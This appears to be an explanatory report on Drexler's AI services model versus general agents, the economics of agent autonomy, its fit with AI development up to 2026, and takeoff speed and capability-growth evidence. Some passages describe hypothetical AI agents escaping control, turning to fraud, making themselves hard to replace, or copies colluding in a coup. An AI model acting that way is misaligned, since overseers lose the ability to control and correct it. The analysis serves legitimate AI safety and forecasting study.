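Even if services can do everything, a single system might do it better. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If AI services also needed similar faculties, developers could save effort by merging the services, and the merged system might learn new tasks as quickly as a person does. Ngo's overall objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

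Shah reaches a similar conclusion from the success of networks trained on whole tasks, which Ngo had also cited. He expects services to come first because structured systems need less computing power, but he thinks a unified agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

Drexler replies that specialisation has advantages for any kind of intelligence. A chemical company employs chemists, engineers and accountants because each can learn and work without knowing most of what the others know. The managers who coordinate them need only part of that knowledge. Drexler finds the same pattern in a translation network that had thousands of small subnetworks, called experts, and a component that chose which of them to use. During training, the experts specialised in different features of language, though no one had assigned these specialities.

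The translation network is good evidence for division of labour, but it also supports Ngo's view. The specialisation arose inside one trained system, without people assigning the roles. Drexler himself calls some of them "peculiar". Developers could get all the efficiency of specialists this way without getting a set of services whose jobs they understand.

Ngo also asks what would coordinate the services. He imagines an overseer service that assigns work to all the others and monitors long projects. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and if it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to achieve them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could keep up with a unified one.

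Hanson mostly sides with Drexler. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he compares the fears of Drexler's critics to Marx and Engels' prediction that capitalism would merge all industries into a few giant firms. Economists now explain the size of firms partly by whether they make what they need or buy it. Making something in-house is better when the work must be closely coordinated with the firm's main decisions or when a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise, buying is usually more efficient, and most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become enormous. Hanson thinks the critics are too quick to assume that the history of firms and of large software projects is irrelevant to AI.

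The comparison with firms is a useful warning against assuming that bigger is always better. But firms stay small partly because managers have limited attention and employees take years to train. Both limits may be weaker for AI systems, since developers can copy a trained model in minutes. A small firm can also run a dangerous agent, so an economy of many small AI companies wouldn't necessarily consist of bounded services.

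Shah later separated two questions that the debate often conflates: whether AI systems will be modular or opaque and integrated, and whether they will pursue long-term goals. He disagreed with Drexler mainly about modularity, but still found it reasonable to expect opaque systems to specialise in bounded tasks and not to search for long-term plans. A single large model can answer a question and stop, so the critics could be right that AI systems will be integrated even if those systems don't become autonomous agents.

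### Waiting for people

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour AI that acts on its own. Holden Karnofsky had proposed "tool AI", which would work like Google Maps, calculating the best options and leaving people to act on them. Gwern replies that people would ultimately rather be driven to their destination than given directions.

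Human approval also takes time. Gwern applies Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which says that if people take up a fraction h of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose human supervisors account for half of the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, even with infinitely fast software.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In a form of chess that allows players to use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to check for blunders. As the software improved, they let it choose more of the moves, and by around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. By then, people contributed mainly by preparing openings.

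Gwern argues more generally that an agent can never be worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only give advice. He notes that the agent would need enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument also assumes that the agent will use its extra options as its owner would like. The same reasoning supports Drexler's position equally well, because his pool of services includes building agents and so can match any agent.

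Gwern adds that agency improves learning. A system that chooses its own data can learn more from less data, just as doctors can end a medical trial early once the result is clear. Drexler's model also allows for this, because the development process can choose the data and then produce a translation system that makes no such choices.

Some of Drexler's services are not tools in Karnofsky's sense, since a self-driving car acts without asking permission at every junction. Drexler accepts that people will hand over decisions in missile defence and financial trading because of the need for speed. He thinks strategy is different, because its quality matters more than its speed. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for retaliation within minutes. An AI that could make excellent strategic decisions could also give people excellent options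 to choose from.

Ngo doubts that this arrangement would last. He sees no reason for a company to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to hold on to their authority, because giving it up would bring growing risks for little benefit. This is plausible for people powerful enough to protect their own jobs, but most employees lack that power.

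In passages that Hanson quotes, McCluskey estimated that human checks on AI-run cancer research might delay a cure by hours or by months. He had not found a realistic case in which such a delay would create a strong incentive to use an AGI agent, but this one came close enough to unsettle him.

### Running a company's purchasing

For example, an imaginary company that makes water pumps places 100 orders every working day, for everything from steel to printer paper. In the services version, one service forecasts which parts the factory will need, another collects quotes, and a third ranks them by price, quality and delivery time. A human buyer chooses one, and a payment service sends no more than the amount she has approved.

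If the buyer spends five minutes on each of the day's 100 orders, the work takes her eight hours and twenty minutes and costs $500 at $60 an hour. The company can reduce this cost by letting the services place 95 routine orders under fixed rules. She then spends twenty minutes on each of the other five, which costs $100 a day.

In the agent version, the company gives one AI a bank account and tells it to keep the factory supplied at the lowest possible cost. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to take part in markets in much this way, sending and receiving money and communicating with people and other agents for whoever employs them. The agent saves the company the last $100 a day it spends on the buyer's time, or $25,000 over 250 working days. One worthless $500,000 contract would cost the company twenty years of those savings. The cost of the buyer's time is therefore a weak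 reason to remove her once the company has automated the routine orders.

Speed could be a better reason to use an agent. Suppose a flood closes the main bearing factory at two in the morning and competitors' software buys the remaining stock by three, hours before the company's buyer arrives at work. The company could prepare for this with a rule that lets its services buy six weeks' worth of bearings at up to 20 per cent above the usual price. The rule would not help if the best response were one nobody had foreseen, such as redesigning the pump to take a different bearing. An agent might think of that, but the managers would want to be consulted about such a change.

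The two arrangements would also make different mistakes. Separate services can each do their job correctly and still get the wrong result. The forecasting service might order parts for a pump that the managers have decided to discontinue, because nobody told it. An agent that reads the managers' messages would be more likely to notice. But an agent that minimises cost might buy bearings that wear out just after the warranty ends, or pay small suppliers so late that they go bankrupt. The buyer might catch both kinds of mistake, unless, after months of good recommendations, she approves everything without reading it.

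The company has more control over the services than it would over a single agent. It can replace the forecasting service without touching payments, but a single agent would be harder to replace because it would hold the passwords and the history of every negotiation. The managers could limit the agent by giving it a monthly budget and a fixed list of goods to buy, then starting a fresh copy each month. The agent would then do the whole job and still be a service in Drexler's sense. If they instead told it to make as much money as possible for as long as possible, it would have reasons to corner the market in bearings and to make itself difficult to replace.

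### The demand for open-ended agents

Ngo expects companies to give their AI goals such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. In his own report, Drexler writes that agents built to maximise money present "particularly difficult problems". He also mentions scientific curiosity and the long-standing ambition to create a humanlike machine, which could lead people to build AGI agents even if services were more useful.

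The owner of a money-making agent would have a practical motive too. Services can carry out a business idea, but somebody has to think of it and choose the services. An agent that finds its own ways of making money spares its owner that work. The owner keeps the profits, while other people may bear much of the damage if the agent turns to fraud or escapes control. An AGI agent could therefore be very attractive to its owner even if it offered no compelling value to society. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that AI laboratories are already trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

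*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, tries to estimate the size of the economic incentive by simulating a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where it can replace workers and researchers entirely. From 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Tool World did better in about 2 per cent of the simulations. The model assumes that people have solved the safety problems of autonomous AI. It also defines Tool World as limited by the number of humans, but Drexler's services wouldn't have that limit because they can automate any task. The difference in growth therefore mostly measures the value of full automation, and it doesn't show how much of that value would require AGI agents.

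If AI can learn to develop a service for any task, Drexler is probably right that people could have superhuman translation, engineering and medical research without building an AGI agent. How many would settle for services depends on what they would lose by not using an agent. The pump company would lose very little by waiting for its buyer, while a trading firm that waited for human approval would lose almost every trade. A failing company might give an agent its last million dollars and an open-ended goal, since it would have little left to lose if the agent got out of control.

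## How well has the services model matched AI development since 2019?

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, an early large language model. ChatGPT and today's coding agents came later, so they offer a test of the services model. The table compares six of Drexler's expectations with events up to late 2026.

| Expectation in 2019 | What happened | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems for separate tasks | A few general models underlie many services, though companies adapt them to particular jobs | Poor for the models, better for the products |
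| Training separate from use | Developers still train a model, fix its parameters and release copies | Good |
| Many instances instead of one mind | Millions of copies run at once, but many are identical | Right about number, doubtful about variety |
| AI tools for AI development | Language models write code and produce training data for other models | Good, but the tools are general |
| Models of human approval | Developers train models on human judgements of their answers | Good |
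| Weak demand for general agents | Companies build and sell general models that can work alone for hours | Poor for agents that do assigned tasks, unclear for AGI agents |

### Where the expectations held

Training and use turned out to be more separate than Drexler had expected. In 2019 he thought AI might have to act in humanlike environments to become generally intelligent, but language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text, without acting in the world. A model can still learn a new method during use, from examples in a user's request, but its parameters stay the same and it loses the method when the session ends unless someone saves it.

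Drexler also expected developers to build models that predict what people approve of, and suggested training them on news, fiction, legal codes and advice columns, and inviting the public to "fool the AI" with difficult cases. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the method that became standard. Developers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a second model to give answers that the first rates highly. To save human labour, some developers let an AI do part of the judging under written principles.

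Drexler imagined the approval model as a separate component that would check an agent's plans. In practice, much of what the approval model learns ends up inside the model that acts, where it is harder to inspect. He also warned that an approval model can judge only the consequences that someone foresees, so it might approve a plan that does unexpected harm.

Developers now use AI tools to build AI, as Drexler predicted, but the tools are less specialised than he expected. In 2019 his examples were programs that searched for better neural network designs. By 2023 the example he found most striking was language models that write training data for other language models. The same model can also write the training code and summarise the results. These examples don't show how much of the research is automated.

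### One model, many services

Drexler pictured all possible tasks as a space tiled by services, and he didn't expect any one service to cover very much of it. In 2019, separate networks recognised faces, classified photographs, played Go and predicted the properties of molecules. He found it "difficult to imagine" what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge.

Drexler's services model was most wrong about foundation models, each of which can perform a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could translate, summarise reports, answer medical questions and write code without being built separately for each task.

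In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett published a critique of the services model that centred on how models would be trained. He had taken Drexler to mean that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation would spread slowly through the economy. Barnett thought this made sense when training was cheap, but that once good performance requires an enormous training run, it is much less wasteful to train one general model and adapt it.

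In Barnett's example, automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so automating a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all hundred cost only about $1.1 trillion. Companies would quickly go from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. Barnett called this one big "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted.

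The change may be more gradual than the example suggests, because generality comes in degrees. Barnett noted that GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3, which was more general than GPT-2. He guessed that training compute would have to grow by five to ten orders of magnitude to get from a model that could automate a few valuable tasks to one that could automate nearly everything people do.

Barnett allowed that Drexler might not have meant that each service would be trained from scratch, and the 2019 report does contain parts of the alternative. Drexler wrote that a network trained for one service could be fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples, for a similar task. He also explained how developers could spread the cost of training over many copies. But he had in mind reuse between similar tasks, and did not foresee that one trained network would serve as the starting point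 for both poetry and programming.

Specialised products are still useful because large models are expensive to run. Barnett expected companies to adapt a general model to a job and then compress it as far as the job allowed. A translation system could be quite small, while an AI chief executive might need to stay as general as possible.

### A few large developers

Barnett also argued that foundation models concentrate the industry. A developer has to pay for the whole training run before it has a product, however many customers it later attracts. He thought a company two orders of magnitude behind the leader would have effectively no market share, which leaves room for only a few firms. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. They give customers an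 alternative, but their makers also have to pay for large training runs.

Concentration is compatible with the services model. Drexler wrote in 2019 that fast progress with proprietary tools could open wide gaps between competitors. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's critique remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole pool of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. But Drexler treated concentration as one of two possibilities, while Barnett considered it nearly certain.

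If many products are built on the same base model, a fault in that model can spread throughout the economy. But a small number of developers is easier to control, and Barnett thought the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another participant was more worried, pointing out that backup systems are useful only if they don't all fail together. For example, if an army relied on several independent AI systems, some might stop another from attempting a coup, while copies with the same fault might all join in.

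The same problem affects Drexler's expectation of many AIs instead of one. A critic in the discussion argued that copies of a model have the same knowledge and much the same values, so if they pursued a goal together they would behave more like one agent than a society. Barnett replied that copies of GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate. Each did a limited job, as Drexler had described, and different instructions could give copies somewhat different values. Barnett was right about GPT-4, but his reply was weaker as a forecast, since developers were already trying to make language models act for longer without supervision.

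### Drexler's own review

Drexler reviewed his report section by section in 2023. He thought its abstract model of AI development fitted events "quite well", even though language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single general technology now provided many services. He had also argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a pool of services, and he conceded that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)".

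His other large concession was that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought and that people would probably build them, though he wrote that the world still seemed to be one of AI services. He did not find language models reassuring on this point, because a model that has learned to imitate all kinds of people can also play a power-seeking AI if someone asks it to.

He still thought that general ability makes specialisation easier, because a few instructions or a little extra training can turn a broad model into a medical assistant or a programmer. He also still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable system of task-focused agents. He expected the main danger to come from people using AI maliciously or irresponsibly.

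Drexler was assessing his own work, and in many of his notes he says only that events were consistent with the original text. Some of his expectations were so broad that it is hard to think of an outcome that would have contradicted them. A reader of Barnett's critique added that a list of hits and misses reveals little about a forecaster's skill without a comparison to other people's forecasts.

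In 2017 Yudkowsky sketched a contrasting scenario in which developers cannot read the preferences of a system built from neural networks. They patch the bad behaviour they can see, but eventually miss an agent hidden inside the system. Barnett credited Yudkowsky with expecting AI to be opaque, and thought Drexler had exaggerated how transparent services would be. But in Yudkowsky's scenario the system modifies parts of itself during training. Barnett thought it more likely, as Drexler did, that AI would first assist human researchers and gradually make them unnecessary.

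### Systems with many components

Drexler has since made a stronger claim. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back on two years of his essays, he writes that "compound, multi-component AI systems have become dominant" and that coordinating them is now central. His footnote quotes Berkeley AI Research, which wrote in February 2024 that the best results increasingly came from systems with multiple components. The quotation doesn't show that such systems had become dominant, and it predates most of the agents now in use.

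The claim also depends on what counts as a component. Under a loose enough definition, almost every AI product is a compound system. For example, a language model connected to a search engine and a calculator has three parts, but nearly all of the system's ability to understand a request comes from the language model.

Biology provides some evidence that the parts of an AI system other than the model matter. Anthropic describes Biomni, a Stanford University system that gives an agent powered by Claude access to hundreds of tools, software packages and data sets. According to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, experts rated Biomni's instructions for cloning DNA at about 4.5 out of 5 across ten tests. This was on a par with instructions from human experts and much better than those from Claude 4 Sonnet alone.

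Laura Luebbert and her team asked several research agents to retrieve sequences from a virus database. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable data set. The team then gave the agents a conventional program that always runs the same search in the same way, and accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. These results are good evidence for combining a general model with ordinary software, but they do not show that a collection of specialised AI models would do better than one general model with the same tools.

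In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who admires Drexler's work, lists questions that the work leaves largely unexplored. He asks when people would want agents even if they had powerful systems that were not agents, and how much economic concentration to expect if only a few companies can build the largest models. These are also the two questions on which the 2019 report fits later events least well. He also asks which effects of AI would arrive first and how a world with such capable technology could go badly wrong.

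Cotton-Barratt reads Drexler's recent work as an attempt to make people aware of what they could build, not as a straight prediction or quite as a recommendation. This reading of the essays is reasonable, but it would mean that almost no evidence could count against the services model. The 2019 report also made claims about what developers would find worthwhile, which can turn out to be wrong.

### Agents that perform services

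Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to find out why its website charges some customers twice. The agent reads the code, makes a change, runs the tests and uses the errors to decide what to try next. It may repeat this for hours without asking anyone. As recently as December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models' time horizon on software tasks, which is based on how long the tasks take people, was below three hours. As of late 2026, the best models often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

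The coding agent is an agent because it plans and acts toward a goal. It is also a service because it works for a client and stops when the fault is fixed or the budget runs out. AIDE², which spent eight days revising another agent's code, was also both an agent and a service.

Teams of agents can perform a service together. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude's search for unknown proteins with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers prompted around 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single agent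 spotted the repeats that led to the enzymes.

The search was a service in that scientists chose the subject and the agents gave them something to test. But Drexler had varied specialists in mind. In 2019 he used biomedical research as an example of work too diverse for developers to hand to one generic system, yet Anthropic gave this part of that research to hundreds of agents that all ran on Claude.

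General models have also moved into work that once seemed to require specialised AI. AlphaFold does one kind of job, predicting the shapes of proteins, extremely well. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Anthropic's Jonah Cool contrasts it with agents that help scientists throughout their daily work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a more independent role, in which Claude designed proteins to attach to chosen targets with minimal human involvement after the first prompt.

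eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's designs for one target succeeded, compared with 3.7 per cent of people's designs in an earlier competition. The comparison overstates Claude's advantage if the competition attracted many beginners. Still, a related general model, Claude Opus 5, interpreted raw data from chemistry instruments in about 20 minutes. Drexler would have expected separate systems for designing protein binders and interpreting chemistry data.

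Companies then sell the general models as specialised products. Claude Science, for example, runs on Anthropic's existing models, R&D World reports. It comes ready for work in genomics and related fields, and Anthropic says its specialist agents can query more than 60 scientific databases. A coordinating agent creates sub-agents for particular tasks, and a reviewer agent checks their citations and calculations before the user sees the results.

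This is close to the organisation Drexler proposed, including the critic. However, a reviewer from the same model family could miss a mistake for the same reason that another agent made it.

All these systems are therefore both services and agents, but they are not AGI agents in the sense of pursuing their own goals, since people assign them tasks that end. So far this supports Drexler's view that AI can do a great deal of valuable work without an AGI agent.

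The reason a system keeps to its task has changed. Drexler's translation system could only translate. A coding agent could do many other things, but it keeps to the shop's website because of its training, its instructions and the limits on its budget and access. Someone could give the same model an open-ended goal by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, without inventing a new kind of AI, though the model might pursue that goal badly.

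### General ability from a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's model as a precedent for their "patchwork AGI hypothesis". They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform any task people routinely do. They argue that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

In one example, several AI agents produce a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second finds company filings and market news, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

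The economic argument is that the best model is too expensive for most jobs. Suppose it can read an invoice for ten cents, while a small specialised model costs one cent per invoice but makes one extra mistake per thousand. A company with a million invoices would save $90,000 by using the small model, and would still save $40,000 if each of the thousand extra mistakes cost $50 to correct. Many such choices could produce an economy of specialised agents that buy skills from one another.

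Common communication standards make networks of AI agents easier to build, since an agent can find and use another company's tools without custom software. These networks might gain general ability slowly as more agents join, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better program for dividing tasks among existing agents.

Tomašev and colleagues count identical copies as an advantage, because agents based on one model may have fewer conflicts and coordinate more easily. Drexler, by contrast, relies on differences between agents to prevent collusion. Both can be right, because similarity helps agents work together but also makes them worse at checking one another.

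Little evidence yet supports the full hypothesis. The enzyme search used hundreds of agents, but only one found the important pattern. The others mainly raised the chance that some agent would look in the right place. Individual models have also become more capable since Tomašev and colleagues wrote, so the case for a patchwork now depends more on the cost of the best models than on gaps in their abilities.

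If a patchwork AGI did emerge, people might not recognise it immediately, because developers usually test one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that, across a wide range of subjects, routinely solve problems no member could solve alone. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

Such a network could include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and gave people only narrow jobs. A laboratory could meet that condition if agents chose the research questions and hired scientists to handle the test tubes, but not if scientists chose the questions and agents searched the databases.

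## Do AI capabilities grow gradually or in jumps?

A claim that AI improves gradually is testable only if it specifies a measure, an interval and an earlier trend. Suppose a translation program improves by two percentage points a year for ten years, until it gets 60 per cent of sentences right, and then reaches 70 per cent a year later. By this measure, it made five years' progress in one. Over the same period, its error rate fell from 60 to 40 per cent in ten years and then to 30 per cent in the last one. Measured by the proportional fall in errors, the last year's progress equals about seven years at the earlier rate.

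Smooth progress looks like a jump to someone who checks rarely. A customer who buys a new version every five years will see a sudden improvement, even if the developers improved the program a little every week. A trend can also become steeper without a jump. The difference matters for forecasts because progress returns to its old rate after a one-off jump, while the gap from the old trend keeps growing after a change of slope.

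### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the recent rate of roughly 3 per cent. Christiano's slow takeoff is also much faster than Bostrom's, which lasts decades or centuries.

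Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. He therefore expected AI that could make the economy grow by 50 per cent a year to arrive before AI that could make it grow by 100 per cent, probably years before.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of how this could look. In the model, AI can replace people perfectly, so world output is the sum of human and AI output. AI output triples every year, and the table holds human output constant at 100.

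| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

If human output stays flat while AI output starts at about 1 per cent of it and triples every year, world output almost doubles in the first four years. With any ordinary growth in human output, it would more than double. It then doubles again in the fifth year. Christiano's test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so this takeoff is slow, even though AI output reaches three times human output in five years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, world output would have grown by only about half when the year of doubling began, and the takeoff would count as fast.

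Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson's model predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. It predicted significantly superhuman AI within another year.

AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, applied the same test to the past by looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only cases it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though estimates of output that far back are very rough. Even the Industrial Revolution was "slow" in Christiano's sense.

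In a 2021 online exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected to the test and its name. Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI would have large effects before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes superintelligence arrives on a fixed date. In his view, the slow curve starts to rise a little earlier than the fast one but reaches the top later. He also doubted that weaker AI would double world output at all, partly because regulation would keep it out of large industries such as housing and medicine.

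This second objection is a good one, because world output depends on what people use AI for as well as what AI can do. A sudden advance in a laboratory might not affect output for years. An AI could also do irreversible damage before it made anyone much richer. Christiano's test is useful for disputes about economic change, but capabilities need a more direct measure.

### Jumps in the history of technology

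AI Impacts also looked for sudden advances in particular technologies. Its researchers extrapolated the past trend in some measure of performance, then calculated how many years of progress on that trend a new record represented. Suppose the fastest Atlantic crossing has been gaining one knot every four years and stands at 20 knots when an aircraft makes the trip at 100. The extra 80 knots equal 320 years of earlier progress. If speeds had instead been doubling every fifty years, the same flight would equal only 116 years.

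Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly caused jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and another five caused jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Some of the jumps came from a new kind of machine. According to AI Impacts (2015, updated until 2021), the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919 advanced the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean by 351 years, and the R-7 missile of 1957 added about 500 years.

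An advance can score high on this measure without being a dramatic invention. Columbus's second voyage in 1493, at 5.8 knots, counts as 1,465 years of progress. The method divides the size of an advance by the earlier rate of improvement, so almost any advance looks enormous if hardly anything had changed before. In a field that improves quickly, such as AI, an advance has to be huge to get ten years ahead of the trend.

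The 37 trends are not a random sample. Discover reported that AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples of abrupt progress, and people sent in cases they already thought contained jumps. AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019) adds that various contributors worked on the investigation over at least four years, using different methods. About one in four of the trends had a large jump, but the rate among technologies in general is probably lower because the sample favored suspected jumps.

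The choice of measure can also inflate the count of jumps. The number of people who use a new device often jumps when it replaces an old one, even if the new one is only slightly better. Christiano's argument applies best to measures that many people have been trying hard to improve, since they will already have made the easy gains. The study still shows that large jumps are possible in measures people cared about, including the speed of weapons, but it gives no reason to expect one in any given year of AI research.

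### Chimpanzees and thresholds

Yudkowsky's main reason to expect a jump in AI is the difference between people and chimpanzees. Hanson had credited this difference to culture. Christiano replied instead that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so their failure at both is weak evidence of how good a slightly smaller brain could have been. AI developers do try to make each model useful, so by his argument they should get a series of increasingly useful systems, without a long period of useless ones.

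In 2021 Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected people to build nuclear power stations either. It selected them for tasks like making stone axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains happened to be general enough for nuclear engineering too. He thought chimpanzees fail because building a power station involves too many unfamiliar problems for an animal without that generality. He conceded that progress might look somewhat different when developers deliberately aim for generality.

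I find this a good argument that general ability can pay off very suddenly.

Brain evolution is weaker evidence about AI, because a company can sell every intermediate model, whereas evolution did not pause to put each intermediate brain to use. AI has also developed abilities in a different order. Language models could write passable essays well before they could carry out a simple errand, and no animal ever had that combination.

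Capabilities could also jump at thresholds where partial abilities combine. An AI that can do nine of the ten steps in running an experiment can't run one alone until it learns the tenth. A nuclear chain reaction has a similar threshold. If each fission causes 0.99 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.01 it grows.

Christiano replies that people can supply whatever the AI lacks. A laboratory would use the system that does nine of the ten steps as soon as it saved time, and a technician would do the tenth. By the time AI could do that step too, employing the technician would be a modest cost and she would not be the only obstacle, so replacing her would bring a modest gain. This argument depends on people filling the gap quickly, so it fails if the missing step comes up a thousand times an hour. It also fails if one mind has to keep track of the whole task, as in Ngo's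 objection to dividing work into services.

### Emergent abilities

Thresholds became a practical question in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one example, models got almost no arithmetic problems right over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply.

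Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They pointed out that many of the tests gave no credit for partly correct answers. A model that got four of the five digits in a sum right scored the same as one that guessed at random. When they gave partial credit, much of the apparent suddenness disappeared. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

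For example, suppose an AI has to complete a task of 100 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. If the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰⁰. The table shows what happens if each generation of the AI makes half as many mistakes as the last.

| Generation | Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
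| 1 | 92% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 96% | 66% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 98% | 78% |

Someone who tests only the long task will see two generations of near-total failure, then a rapid rise, which they could have predicted by measuring the steady improvement on individual steps. A customer who needs the whole task done gets little from the second generation and a great deal from the fifth, so the jump in usefulness is real even though the underlying progress is smooth.

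The calculation also ignores that real agents can notice a mistake and go back to fix it. An agent that learns to check its work may improve much faster on long tasks than we would predict from its accuracy on single steps.

Later work found that the choice of measure does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then began to rise, even with measures that gave partial credit. A particular ability can therefore appear quite abruptly while loss falls smoothly, and a forecaster who knows the loss still has to find the threshold.

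### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has produced the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success from the time the task takes humans. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

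The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon may still fail at other two-hour jobs, because the test tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work.

The table of 100 steps suggests one reason horizons might grow exponentially. With 98 per cent accuracy per step, an AI has an even chance of completing about 34 steps in a row. At 99 per cent it can complete 69, and at 99.5 per cent it can complete 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the AI can complete, so horizons would grow exponentially if the error rate kept halving at regular intervals.

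METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time of AI models' time horizons at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The exact rate depends on the choice of tasks. An older set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024, but both sets suggest acceleration.

So far the acceleration has not required very large jumps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that much larger training runs might bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. The runs took place, but progress was only about 50 per cent faster than its historical rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes having underestimated progress. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about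 five for a model released two and a half months earlier.

The increase from 320 minutes to 12 hours was a small jump when measured by how long it would have taken at earlier rates of progress. It is 1.17 doublings, which would take 104 days at 89 days per doubling, or about 229 days at the slower long-run rate. It took about 76 days. The uncertainty is also large, with METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 running from 5.3 to 66 hours.

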